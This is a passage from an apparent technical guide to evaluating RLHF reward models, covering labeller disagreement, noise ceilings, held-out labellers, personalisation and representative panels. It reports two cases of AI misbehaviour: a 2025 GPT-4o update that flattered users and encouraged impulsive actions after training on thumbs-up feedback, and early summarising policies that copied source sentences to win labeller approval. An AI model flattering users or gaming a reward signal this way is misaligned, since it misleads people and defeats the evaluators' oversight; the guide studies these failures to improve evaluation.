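The accuracy ceiling may be much higher for majority labels. Zhu and colleagues warn that a score above 78% on their data very likely reflects a leak or misaligned labels. They reason that a perfect model would get every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs, for a total of 76.7%. But a model may be able to predict more than half of the 3–2 majorities. If 70% of designers preferred the same response in every pair, panels of five would split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 about 17%, 39% and 44% of the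 time, close to the shares in the data. A model that always picked the response most designers preferred would then match 84% of the majorities without any leak.

### Scoring against the split itself

Accuracy does not measure how well a reward model predicts the split between people. Three models that always favour the popular response in the invented dataset would all score 75% on single votes, even if they predicted different levels of support for it. Suppose the first predicts the true share in each pair, which is 90% or 60% depending on the pair, while the second predicts 75% for every pair and the third 90%. Their average log losses are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.65. Log loss also has a floor when people disagree, and 0.50 is the lowest average that any model could reach on this dataset.

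An evaluator can compute log loss from single votes but needs repeated votes to estimate the floor. Small panels give only a rough idea of the split, since a 3–2 vote can easily come from a population divided evenly or 70 to 30. Averaging over many pairs is safer than treating three votes out of five as exactly 60% support.

### What happens when the contested pairs go

Some developers remove pairs on which labellers disagree. Suppose three people judge each pair in the invented dataset, and the evaluator keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. About 73% of the pairs at 0.9 remain, but only 28% of those at 0.6. The ideal model's score rises from 75% to 94%.

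Easier pairs explain only part of that jump. If a fourth person judged the remaining pairs, the model would match 82% of their choices. The other 12 points arise because the filter selects votes as well as pairs. It keeps a pair only if all three labellers agreed, so the remaining labels mostly favour the response most people prefer.

The filtered score measures how well the reward model does where people agree. This can be useful, but it no longer estimates how often a user will agree with the model across ordinary requests. The original public release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, left out samples with high disagreement, so any accuracy computed on it has the same limitation.

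Zhang, Wang and colleagues restored those samples in *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first circulated in 2024). They also used MultiPref, which has four labels per pair. They called a pair contested if labellers chose different winners, unless every labeller had recorded a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

They then read a sample of contested pairs from each dataset to work out why people had disagreed, allowing several causes for each pair. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an unclear request played a part in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. These figures rest on the researchers' own judgements, on which they agreed only moderately, but they suggest that the correction that assumes one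 right answer suits only a minority of contested pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on each dataset, all from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and tested whether they could detect contested pairs. They counted a pair as contested only if there were strong preferences on both sides. The detection score is the probability that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. A Bradley–Terry model can indicate disagreement only through a small gap between its two scores. Their mean-and-variance model instead predicts an average score for each response and how much people's scores will vary around it.

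| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The third model had some success at detecting contested pairs, while the first did no better than guessing, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. Each test set had only 500 pairs, perhaps 55 to 75 of them strongly contested, so the scores slightly below 0.5 may be due to chance.

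Training on every label, including dissenting votes, instead of only the majority label did not improve the detection of disagreement on MultiPref. It made the model less confident everywhere. The average probability the model gave to the response it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where people agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most people called ties. A single gap between reward scores is also a poor way to express disagreement, since a gap of zero could mean that nobody cares which response wins or that people are evenly split and care a great deal.

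Zhang and colleagues propose removing contested prompts from benchmarks in which a language model acts as judge. Of the 50 prompts their method ranked most divisive in WildBench, one such benchmark, 21 produced disagreement over whether the assistant should comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the compliant response every time. Removing such prompts makes sense in a test of general ability, because the judge would otherwise penalise models for defensible refusals. In a test of a reward model, it is better to keep them and report their results separately, because users will go on sending such prompts and a policy trained on a confident score will learn to take one side.

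### Labellers who disagree with themselves

If 60% of votes favour one response, 60% of people may always prefer it while 40% always prefer the other, or every person may waver and choose it 60% of the time. In both cases, two people agree 52% of the time, and a standard reward model can reach at most 60% accuracy. A personalised model could in principle reach 100% in the first case, but information about the person would not help in the second. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because they would repeat their answers 100% of the time in the first and 52% in the second.

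Zhu and colleagues looked for camps among their designers without collecting repeat judgements. They counted how often the panel's majorities formed a cycle, with image A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Random votes would produce a cycle for 21% of prompts, and the designers produced one for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. They conclude that the designers share a weak common taste and don't form camps. That conclusion is too strong, because if there were two camps with exactly opposite tastes, the larger one would win every vote and its consistent ranking would never produce a cycle.

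Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not record a stable preference, and that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, one user rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

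It is hard to say how common such cases are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM (20%). In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, the figure is 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). PRISM users rated up to four responses at once, so the larger count may well include different responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

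Their most prominent result is that filtering out inconsistent labellers flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. To measure inconsistency, they sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from grouping that person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across themes. They did not ask anyone the same question twice for this result.

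However, prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm at 10 and a request for methods at 95 is drawing a sensible distinction but gets a high ratio, while someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 and everything about money at 20 gets a low one. So the measure partly separates people who judge by topic from people who judge by severity.

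Splitting raters by consistency also separates strict people from lenient ones. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only that half would flip some labels from harmless to harmful even if every rating were a considered opinion. Careless answers could produce the same pattern, because random ratings average about 50, which looks lenient if most prompts are harmful. We therefore can't tell from the flips whether the less consistent raters were lenient or careless.

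Ghafouri and colleagues also don't compare the filter with removing people at random, which would flip some prompts too. If 52 of 100 people rate a prompt as harmful, keeping a random 50 of the 100 would reverse the majority about a third of the time, counting ties as half. They repeatedly drew five labellers per prompt and took the majority. Compared with draws from everybody, 17 prompts flipped when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the inconsistent half. They don't say how many prompts the 18.6% is based on. It could be 17 out of about 91, or all 28 flips out of about 150, in which case it would include flips from keeping the inconsistent half.

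Ghafouri and colleagues argue that careless labelling does not explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks. They also argue that better statistical models could not account for the noise, because an answer from somebody with no opinion contains nothing to model, and because the inconsistency here leans towards leniency and so does not cancel out. Neither argument rules out that the lenient labellers hold a different view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and say that more widely used datasets lack the repeated questions needed to measure the problem.

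Collecting those repeats is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each labeller 5–8% of their items again, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. At 50 cents a judgement, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements adds \$250 to a bill of \$5,000. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is too few to judge individuals precisely. With 20 repeats, a measured self-agreement of 80% has a standard error of about nine points. But 40 labellers with 20 repeats each provide 800 repeats, enough to estimate how much of the disagreement in a dataset comes from labellers differing with each other and how much from labellers being inconsistent with themselves.

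## Testing on labellers who gave no training data

To check that a reward model has learnt more than its labellers' habits, the evaluator needs judgements from people whose comparisons were not used in training. The evaluator can usually get these from existing data by leaving some labellers out of the training set.

### Leaving out one group of labellers at a time

The method is cross-validation by labeller, which requires each person to keep the same ID throughout the project. If a vendor issues new IDs with every batch of work, the same person's labels can end up in both the training and test data.

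1. Reserve about a tenth of the prompts, with every judgement on them, for testing.
2. Divide the labellers at random into five groups with similar amounts of data. Otherwise, leaving out the most productive group would shrink the training set most, and accuracy could fall for that reason alone.
3. Train five reward models with the same settings, each on the unreserved comparisons from four of the groups.
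4. Score each labeller's reserved comparisons with all five models. Four of them trained on that labeller's other judgements and one did not.

The evaluator then subtracts the fifth model's accuracy from the average of the other four. If the four models average 74% on one labeller's reserved pairs and the fifth scores 71%, leaving that labeller out of training lowers accuracy by three points. Easier prompts or a careless labeller can't explain the difference, because all five models rank the same comparisons. The average drop over all labellers estimates the drop for further labellers of the same kind. Leaving out a whole recruitment wave, which a reward model may have partly memorised, is a harder test.

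### Separating new labellers from new prompts

Without matched comparisons, a fall in accuracy on new labellers may come from their prompts. The crossed design described earlier separates the two effects, but it needs new labellers who judged known prompts. PRISM has none, because the participants wrote their own prompts. An evaluator can still compare known and new participants on new prompts by holding back some of the known participants' conversations. This comparison is less clean because people tend to return to the same subjects, so the known participants' held-back prompts are more like the training prompts than the new participants' prompts are.

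Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) collected data for all four cells of the crossed design in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They used language models to simulate PRISM's users and supply 50 judgements per prompt, because PRISM itself lacked the necessary overlap. The design is sound, but the results are for simulated users.

### Why more comparisons don't replace more labellers

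A reward model predicts some people better than others. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of its true accuracy from one labeller to the next, $L$ the number of test labellers, $m$ the number of comparisons from each and $p$ the average accuracy. The standard error for labellers of this kind is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)}.$$

More comparisons per person shrink only the second term. With an average accuracy of 70% and a spread of five points between labellers, the formula gives:

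| Labellers | Comparisons each | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 250 | 2,000 | 2.0 points |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 1.3 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |
| 40 | 5,000 | 200,000 | 0.8 points |

Collecting a hundred times as much data from the same 40 people lowers the error only from 1.3 to 0.8 points, and collecting even more wouldn't lower it much further. With only eight new labellers, the error can't go below 1.8 points, so a three-point drop on new labellers might be due to chance. Rotating the groups helps because all 40 people then take a turn as new labellers.

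A small study by Shenfeld and colleagues shows how much people can differ. They asked 28 volunteers to make 30 choices each and used the first 15 to learn each person's preferences. In the last 15, the volunteer chose between an ordinary GPT-4o response and one adapted to them. The adapted response won 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The 420 test choices carried about as much information as 92 independent ones, and the interval would have been less than half as wide if all 420 had been independent.

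### InstructGPT's two tests

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on new labellers in two ways. For the first, they split the labellers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. They trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, holding out each group in turn and using three random seeds. Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% on labellers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% on those in the held-out group.

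The appendix lists the same figures as "inter- and intra-group" accuracies, in that order, which would give the held-out labellers the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues apparently swapped the labels there, since their main text gives the held-out group 69.6%.

The gap between the two scores is 2.8 points. The paper doesn't define the ± figures. If they are standard errors and the scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.9 to 4.7 points. The true uncertainty could be larger, because the team had only about 40 people and repeating the training with new seeds adds no labellers. The paper also doesn't report whether both scores used the same prompts, so different prompts may account for part of the gap. The result does support the limited conclusion that most of what the reward model had learnt carried over to other members of the same team.

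The second test used separate labellers from the same vendors, who produced no training data and, unlike the original team, took no screening test. They judged the outputs of the finished policies and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did. This is evidence that the improvement in the assistant didn't depend on the tastes of the people who trained it. But we can infer little from it about the reward model's accuracy on close pairs, because the training labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and two groups with rather different tastes could still agree about a difference that large.

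The new labellers also agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time against 72.6% for the training labellers. By the earlier formula, a reward model could correctly predict at most 87% of the new labellers' single votes and 84% of the training labellers'. An evaluator who compares reward-model accuracy between two groups should therefore report the agreement within each, because a model can score as well on the more consistent group even when it matches that group's preferences less closely.

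All these labellers were contractors from the same vendors, so neither test sampled a different population or measured how closely the labellers resemble the assistant's users.

### Held-out users in PRISM

PRISM allows testing on hundreds of new people at once. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 21,474 comparisons from 1,113 participants and tested it on 5,402 comparisons from 278 others. The model ranked 64.00% of the test comparisons correctly without using any data from the people in the test. If its accuracy varied between users by five points, as assumed in the table of standard errors, the standard error would be about 0.7 points.

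Other standard reward models score similarly. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) supplies a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, that divides users into 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing, and balances the three sets by how many comparisons each user gave. The benchmark includes 723 PRISM users, after dropping those whose data did not suit personalisation. On the benchmark's PRISM data, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 63.3% for a fine-tuned reward model with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% for one with 70 billion.

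It is hard to say whether 64% is poor, because the noise ceiling is unknown. Two PRISM participants almost never judged the same responses, so the data can't show how often they would have agreed.

Raj also gives no matching figure for known users, so the result doesn't show how much the change of users affected accuracy. *One Adapts to Any* gives both figures for a standard Bradley–Terry model, averaged over 20 random splits of 1,287 PRISM users into halves. The model scored 64.3% on new comparisons from known users and 64.2% on new users. On Reddit summaries, with 20 known labellers who each supplied 100 training comparisons, it scored 67.8% for both known and new labellers.

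These results show no loss, while InstructGPT's reward model lost nearly three points. The amount of data per person may explain the difference. InstructGPT's training set had 33,000 prompts, or about 800 for each of 40 labellers, which gave the reward model far more opportunity to learn individual habits. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, though it would be easy to fix the total number of comparisons and vary how many labellers supply them.

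### Predicting people after a few of their comparisons

In research on personalised reward models, an "unseen user" usually means someone who gave no training data but supplies a few comparisons before the test. This task is easier than Raj's. A score on people who have supplied no data estimates how well the reward model works for someone on their first visit, while a score after ten comparisons estimates how well it works for someone who has already answered ten questions.

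Many of these methods learn several shared reward functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ from the training users and give each person $u$ a set of weights:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

For a new person, the method keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only the weights. Suppose one function rewards detail and the other rewards brevity. Response A scores 1.8 for detail and 0.2 for brevity, and response B scores 0.6 and 1.0. With equal weights, A scores higher overall, 1.0 to 0.8. If the person's first few choices favour short answers and so shift the weights to 0.2 for detail and 0.8 for brevity, B scores higher, 0.92 to 0.52.

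Some kinds of adaptation can't improve pairwise accuracy. Raj's main method learns how each person uses the 0–100 rating scale by fitting a slope and an offset that convert reward scores into that person's ratings. It blends each personal fit with the population average, relying more on the average when the person has given few ratings. This reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points. But a positive slope and an offset can't change which response in a pair scores higher, so accuracy stays the same. About four fifths of the people in this second test had also supplied training data for the reward model, so the smaller error doesn't show how well the method works for new users.

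### How much the extra comparisons help

Three papers have compared the same methods on known and new PRISM users. Bose and colleagues found that their method, LoRe, did far better than the standard model on new users, while PAL did well only on known ones. Neither finding has held up in the two later papers, *One Adapts to Any* and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which introduces a method called VRF:

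| Accuracy on known / new users | Standard model | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 64.0% / 61.0% | 70.8% / 59.0% | 71.0% / 71.0% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 64.3% / 64.2% | 61.7% / 61.4% | 63.0% / 63.1% |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* | 60.0% / 60.2% | 60.8% / 60.8% | 60.4% / 59.7% |

The third row comes from a much smaller language model, which may explain its lower scores. The second row is harder to explain, because *One Adapts to Any* used a setup close to the original, and LoRe's score on new users was still eight points lower. Until someone explains the difference, Bose and colleagues' 71% is weak evidence that a few comparisons can improve accuracy by ten points.

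The gains from the newer methods are small. VRF scores 61.6% on new PRISM users, 1.4 points above the standard model. The method in *One Adapts to Any* scores 65.2%, one point above it, but this version builds on a newer pretrained reward model. With the older one, it scores 64.9%.

Personalisation can also make predictions for new people worse. The VRF paper reports that, on simulated users with very different preferences, Shenfeld and colleagues' method scored 94.4% on known users and 81.1% on new ones. The standard model scored 90.3% and 90.5%. Choosing the method with the higher accuracy on known users would have lowered accuracy on new users by more than nine points.

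Some of these comparisons are fragile because they involve few people. *PerSPL* (2026) tested on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare responses from anonymous language models. Each run had 19 known users and 19 new users, who supplied 12 comparisons each. Its method beat LoRe by 2.66 points on new users, with an interval from 1.13 to 4.28. The five runs reshuffled the same 38 people, so they can't show how the result would vary with different people.

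### Leaks between a new person's examples and test pairs

Keeping new users out of training doesn't prevent leaks between a user's examples and their test pairs. PersonalRewardBench converts each PRISM turn into all possible pairs of its responses. If an evaluator splits these pairs at random, the examples can imply some of the test answers by transitivity, and a method can score well without learning anything about the user's tastes. Each conversation should therefore go entirely to the examples or entirely to the test. Shenfeld and colleagues use a stricter design, taking the examples from prompts in the training set and the test pairs from new prompts.

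Tuning can also leak information from the test set. If a developer chooses the number of adaptation steps by accuracy on the new users' test pairs, those users become validation data. PersonalRewardBench avoids this by using a separate set of users for validation.

Two further scores show whether the examples carry personal information: the same model's accuracy with no examples, and its accuracy with examples from a different, randomly chosen user. If accuracy is just as high with the other user's examples, the improvement comes from a better shared model. VRF's lead over its closest competitor on PRISM was largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user had supplied only one comparison. One choice reveals little about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from the shared model.

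### Finding the people a reward model serves badly

An average over new users can hide people whose preferences the reward model consistently mispredicts. *One Adapts to Any* therefore reports accuracy for the worst-served users. For one version of its method, accuracy averaged 37.9% for the worst-served 10% of new PRISM users, 43.9% for the worst 20% and 53.2% for the worst half.

However, luck alone could produce these figures. Raj's version of PRISM has about 19 comparisons per person, so holding back half would leave about ten for testing. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user, and each user had ten test pairs, the worst 10%, 20% and 50% of users would average about 37%, 44% and 53%. The number of test pairs per person may differ, but these averages are so close to the reported ones that the results are poor evidence that some users are harder to predict than others.

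The evaluator can rank the users by the reward model's accuracy on half of their test pairs, then score the worst tenth on the other half. If their low scores were only bad luck, accuracy on the second half will return to about 65%. If it stays near 40%, the reward model predicts those users' preferences poorly.

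## From the labeller pool to wider human judgement

A test on new labellers from the same pool cannot reveal a mistake that the whole pool shares. Suppose the instructions ask for thorough answers, and all forty labellers pick the longer response in every pair. A reward model that always scores the longer response higher will match all forty, and any new labeller who reads the same instructions. Its accuracy and the noise ceiling are both 100%, since nobody disagrees. But if 70% of the assistant's users prefer the shorter response, the reward model will match a random user's choice only 30% of the time.

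### Why a pool differs from the people it stands for

Recruitment is the most obvious reason labellers' judgements can differ from the public's. Labelling work attracts people who have the time, accept the pay and read the language of the instructions fluently, and developers then screen the applicants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that InstructGPT's researchers counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. A pool chosen this way will lean towards the researchers' taste.

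The instructions matter too, because the same people may answer differently when the question changes. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed a Reddit post to somebody who could read only the summary. That standard favours coverage, but a reader deciding whether to open the post may want something shorter. They call the trade-off between length and coverage arbitrary, and controlling for length lowered their models' win rate against human-written summaries by about five points. Instructions can also be vague. InstructGPT's labellers had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have applied company policy, their own standards or those of their community. Their labels may therefore mix answers to several questions.

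Labellers may also lack the time or knowledge to judge well. A labeller with three minutes per pair can't check every citation in a legal answer, so they may choose the response with the more confident tone or tidier layout. Given an hour, a lawyer might choose the other response, and so might the same labeller.

Finally, most labellers judge prompts that other people wrote. If the prompt is "explain my blood test", they have to guess whether the writer is a nurse or a frightened patient. In the Reddit data, the people who wrote the posts had also summarised them. After the correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger model to the writers' own about 65% of the time. The model's summaries may well be better for a stranger, but only the writer knows what the post was meant to get across. Stiennon and colleagues reduced the guesswork by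 using only forums that a general reader could follow.

An evaluator can separate these causes by collecting fresh judgements on the same few hundred pairs and changing one condition at a time. New people judge with the old instructions, and the old labellers judge once with new instructions and once with more time and reference material. Where possible, the people who wrote the prompts judge the responses to their own requests. The evaluator also needs the old labellers to repeat the task under the original conditions, because inconsistent labellers change some answers anyway. If 15% of choices change in that repeat, 18% with new instructions and 35% with more time, haste is probably the main problem.

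### Agreement between labellers and researchers

Several of these causes affected an early OpenAI project at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained reward models for tasks such as continuing a story in a positive tone and summarising Reddit posts and news articles. They bought the labels from Scale AI, a data company. Its workers read instructions and about 100 examples of the researchers' own choices, then picked the best of four texts.

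The summarising policies learnt to copy whole sentences from the source, yet labellers preferred their output to reference summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the instructions were partly responsible, since they told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Some labellers also seem to have checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

The same workforce had supplied the training data and judged the finished policies, so workers could take the same shortcut in both tasks and the final evaluation could miss it. Ziegler and colleagues called such evaluation "perilous". The results showed that the reward model and policy had fitted the labellers' choices, but not that those choices captured what the researchers cared about. Ziegler and colleagues printed output samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

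A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, tried to bring the labellers' judgements closer to the researchers'. They trained labellers in detail, answered their questions in a shared chat room, sent them regular feedback and monitored agreement throughout the project. They also stopped collecting labels continuously while the model trained, and instead sent out comparisons for labelling in large batches.

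On a subset of tasks, labellers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time (± one standard error). The 4-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it is not evidence that labellers agree with researchers more often than researchers agree with each other.

The raw figures from the two projects aren't comparable, because random guessing gives 25% agreement when people choose from four texts and 50% when they choose from two. A rough correction subtracts chance agreement and divides by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

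$$\frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

| Project | Researchers with each other | Labellers with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 60% (corrected: 0.47) | 46% on Reddit summaries (0.28) |
| 2020, better of two | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, while labeller agreement rose from well below that level to roughly the same level. The texts differed, so this is only a loose comparison, but it suggests that the closer supervision worked.

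Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing summaries that were good "according to our judgments", and hired labellers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. Their agreement figures support the claim that the labels stood in for the researchers' opinions, but provide little evidence about the opinions of Reddit's readers. Training labellers to agree with researchers could even make the pool less like those readers.

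### When users liked the wrong update

Asking the assistant's actual users removes the recruitment problem, but they may not give a considered judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

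OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before release, the company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

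The clicks probably contributed to the problem, since OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable responses, but the case doesn't prove that they caused it. OpenAI describes its account as an early assessment and thinks that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that the assistant's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. It gives no accuracy figures for any reward model.

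A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A click records how someone feels about one reply, perhaps seconds after reading it. A person who enjoys being told that their business plan is brilliant may feel differently after losing money on it. A reward model could predict the clicks perfectly and still reward advice that people come to regret.

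### Whose judgement should count

The OpenAI cases involve three possible standards: the researchers' opinions, the users' immediate reactions and the users' later views. Choosing among them requires deciding what human judgements are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for these judgements.

Under *extension*, labellers apply the developer's judgement to cases that the developer has no time to consider. The developer can overrule them when they get its view wrong. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, along with the work of Stiennon and colleagues.

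Under *evidence*, people tell the developer something it doesn't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct, or a community's views, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. Expertise matters for facts, while a representative sample is the usual way to learn what a community thinks.

Under *authority*, people have a right to help decide how the assistant behaves because they represent the wider population. They don't have to be experts or find a correct answer. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He argues that the group must be random or representative, and that the developer must agree to be bound by its decisions. A company that surveys the public but reserves the right to ignore the result has gathered evidence without giving anybody authority.

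Coyne writes about the people who supply training labels, but the same distinctions can guide the choice of a test panel:

| Role | Panel | Example question | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developer's staff, or people trained to apply their standards | Which response best fits our policy? | Staff correct mistaken labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Which response gives the right dose? | Experts check sources and resolve errors |
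| Evidence about views | A representative sample of the community | Which response is more offensive? | The split between people is part of the result |
| Authority | A random, representative group whose decision binds the developer | How should the assistant handle this request? | A voting rule agreed beforehand settles it |

The same reward model could score well with one panel and badly with another, and both scores would be correct. Suppose company policy tells the assistant to refuse a certain political question, staff unanimously prefer the refusal, and 65% of the public prefer an answer. A reward model that favours refusal scores 100% on this pair of responses against the staff's votes and 35% against the public's.

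If an evaluator recruits a representative panel and then removes members who disagree with the developer, the panel no longer represents the public. Agreement between labellers is a sensible quality check when they are applying a shared policy or reporting a fact, but a poor one when the purpose is to measure how much people differ.

Coyne recommends different roles for different qualities. He would generally let the developer decide the assistant's tone, consult representative people about offensiveness, and use a public body with authority for political controversies. He therefore suggests collecting data separately for each quality, but acknowledges that this leaves open how much weight each should get when they conflict. Extension may still be preferable where public input seems attractive, because it leaves no doubt that the developer is responsible for the assistant's behaviour.

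### Drawing a panel from the target population

To make a claim about a wider population, the evaluator has to define that population before recruiting anybody. "Users" is ambiguous because it could mean counting each person equally or each conversation equally. Suppose 10% of users have 60% of the conversations, and a reward model predicts these heavy users' preferences with 75% accuracy and everybody else's with 65%. Its accuracy is 71% averaged over conversations, which a random sample of conversations would estimate, but only 66% averaged over people, which would require a random sample of people.

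The panel should come from outside the labeller pool. The evaluator can invite a random sample of account holders or use a survey company that recruits from the general population. Either way, the evaluator should record how many people declined and whatever is known about them, because those who accept may have more time or like AI more.

Panel members can judge responses to their own prompts and to a shared set that everyone judges. Their own prompts show whether the reward model works for them on requests they understand. With the shared set, the evaluator can compare groups without differences in subject affecting the comparison. Collecting several votes per pair from each group also allows the evaluator to estimate how much members of that group disagree.

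The panel's instructions need as much care as its sampling, because a representative panel that follows the labellers' instructions may reproduce the labellers' answers. People asked "Which response would you rather receive?" give their own preference, but if asked "Which response would most people prefer?" they have to guess about others. A small trial with both versions would show whether the wording changes the result.

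### Accuracy by group and reweighting

Suppose a reward model has 74% accuracy for group A and 62% for group B. A makes up 80% of the labeller pool but only half of the target population. Overall accuracy in any mixture is

$$\mathrm{acc} = \sum_g \pi_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g,$$

where $\pi_g$ is each group's share. In the pool this gives $0.8 \times 74 + 0.2 \times 62 = 71.6\%$, and in the target population $0.5 \times 74 + 0.5 \times 62 = 68\%$. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, only the mixture of people.

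A different mixture can also change which model is best. Here is a second reward model that is less accurate for A and more accurate for B:

| Reward model | Group A | Group B | Labeller pool (80/20) | Target population (50/50) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74% | 62% | 71.6% | 68% | 62% |
| Second | 70% | 68% | 69.6% | 69% | 68% |

The first model scores higher on the pool, but the second scores higher on the target population and on worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for whichever group the model predicts least well. Worst-group accuracy is useful when a developer wants to guarantee a minimum accuracy for every group. It doesn't account for the group's size, so it should be reported alongside the population average.

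An evaluator who has only the pool's test data can reweight it. Each comparison from A gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, and each one from B gets $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The weighted accuracy is 68%.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the pool has 32 people from group A and 8 from group B, each with 50 test comparisons, and the model's accuracy varies by five points between people in the same group, the standard error rises from about 1.3 points to 1.7, because half of the estimate now depends on eight people. A new panel with 20 people from each group would bring the standard error back to 1.3.

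More seriously, reweighting assumes that the pool's members of B resemble other members of B. They may not, since they chose labelling work and passed the developer's screening. If the model's accuracy for B outside the pool is 55%, its true accuracy for the population is 64.5%, but reweighting will still give 68%. Reweighting also cannot recover the views of people whom the pool lacks entirely.

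Reweighting test results also doesn't change the reward model. Improving its accuracy for B requires a change in training, such as adding more comparisons from B. Coyne describes a 2022 method called jury learning, which predicts each labeller's answer separately and lets the developer choose which groups should decide the result, and in what proportions. This makes the choice of weights explicit, but the developer or someone else must still justify it.

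Groups can also differ in how much their members agree, as InstructGPT's two sets of labellers did. Suppose two members of A agree 80% of the time and two members of B agree 60% of the time. By the earlier formula, no standard reward model could exceed about 89% on single votes from A or 72% on those from B. The model gets 74% and 62%, which is about 15 points below the limit for A and 10 below the limit for B. The 12-point gap between its scores on the two groups could come largely from disagreement within B.

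### Small groups and demographic labels

With eight people from B, the standard error of the group's accuracy is about three points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 56% to 68%. Luck alone can make a worst-group score look alarming, as with the worst-served users in PRISM. If a model is 70% accurate for each of 60 groups, and each group supplies 100 independent comparisons, the lowest score will average about 59%. The evaluator should choose the groups beforehand and retest the worst one on new people before concluding that the model serves that group badly.

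Dividing a panel by several characteristics at once soon leaves few people in each group. Five age bands, four regions and six levels of education make 120 combinations, so a panel of 1,200 people has an average of ten in each, and some will be empty. If a small group matters, the evaluator can recruit more of its members than its share of the population would require, then weight each one less in the overall average.

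Coyne distinguishes a representative panel, which has about the same proportions as the population, from a diverse one, which includes a wide range of people. Proportions matter for estimating what the population thinks, but a range of experience may matter more for discovering harms, because people outside a group often fail to anticipate what would hurt its members.

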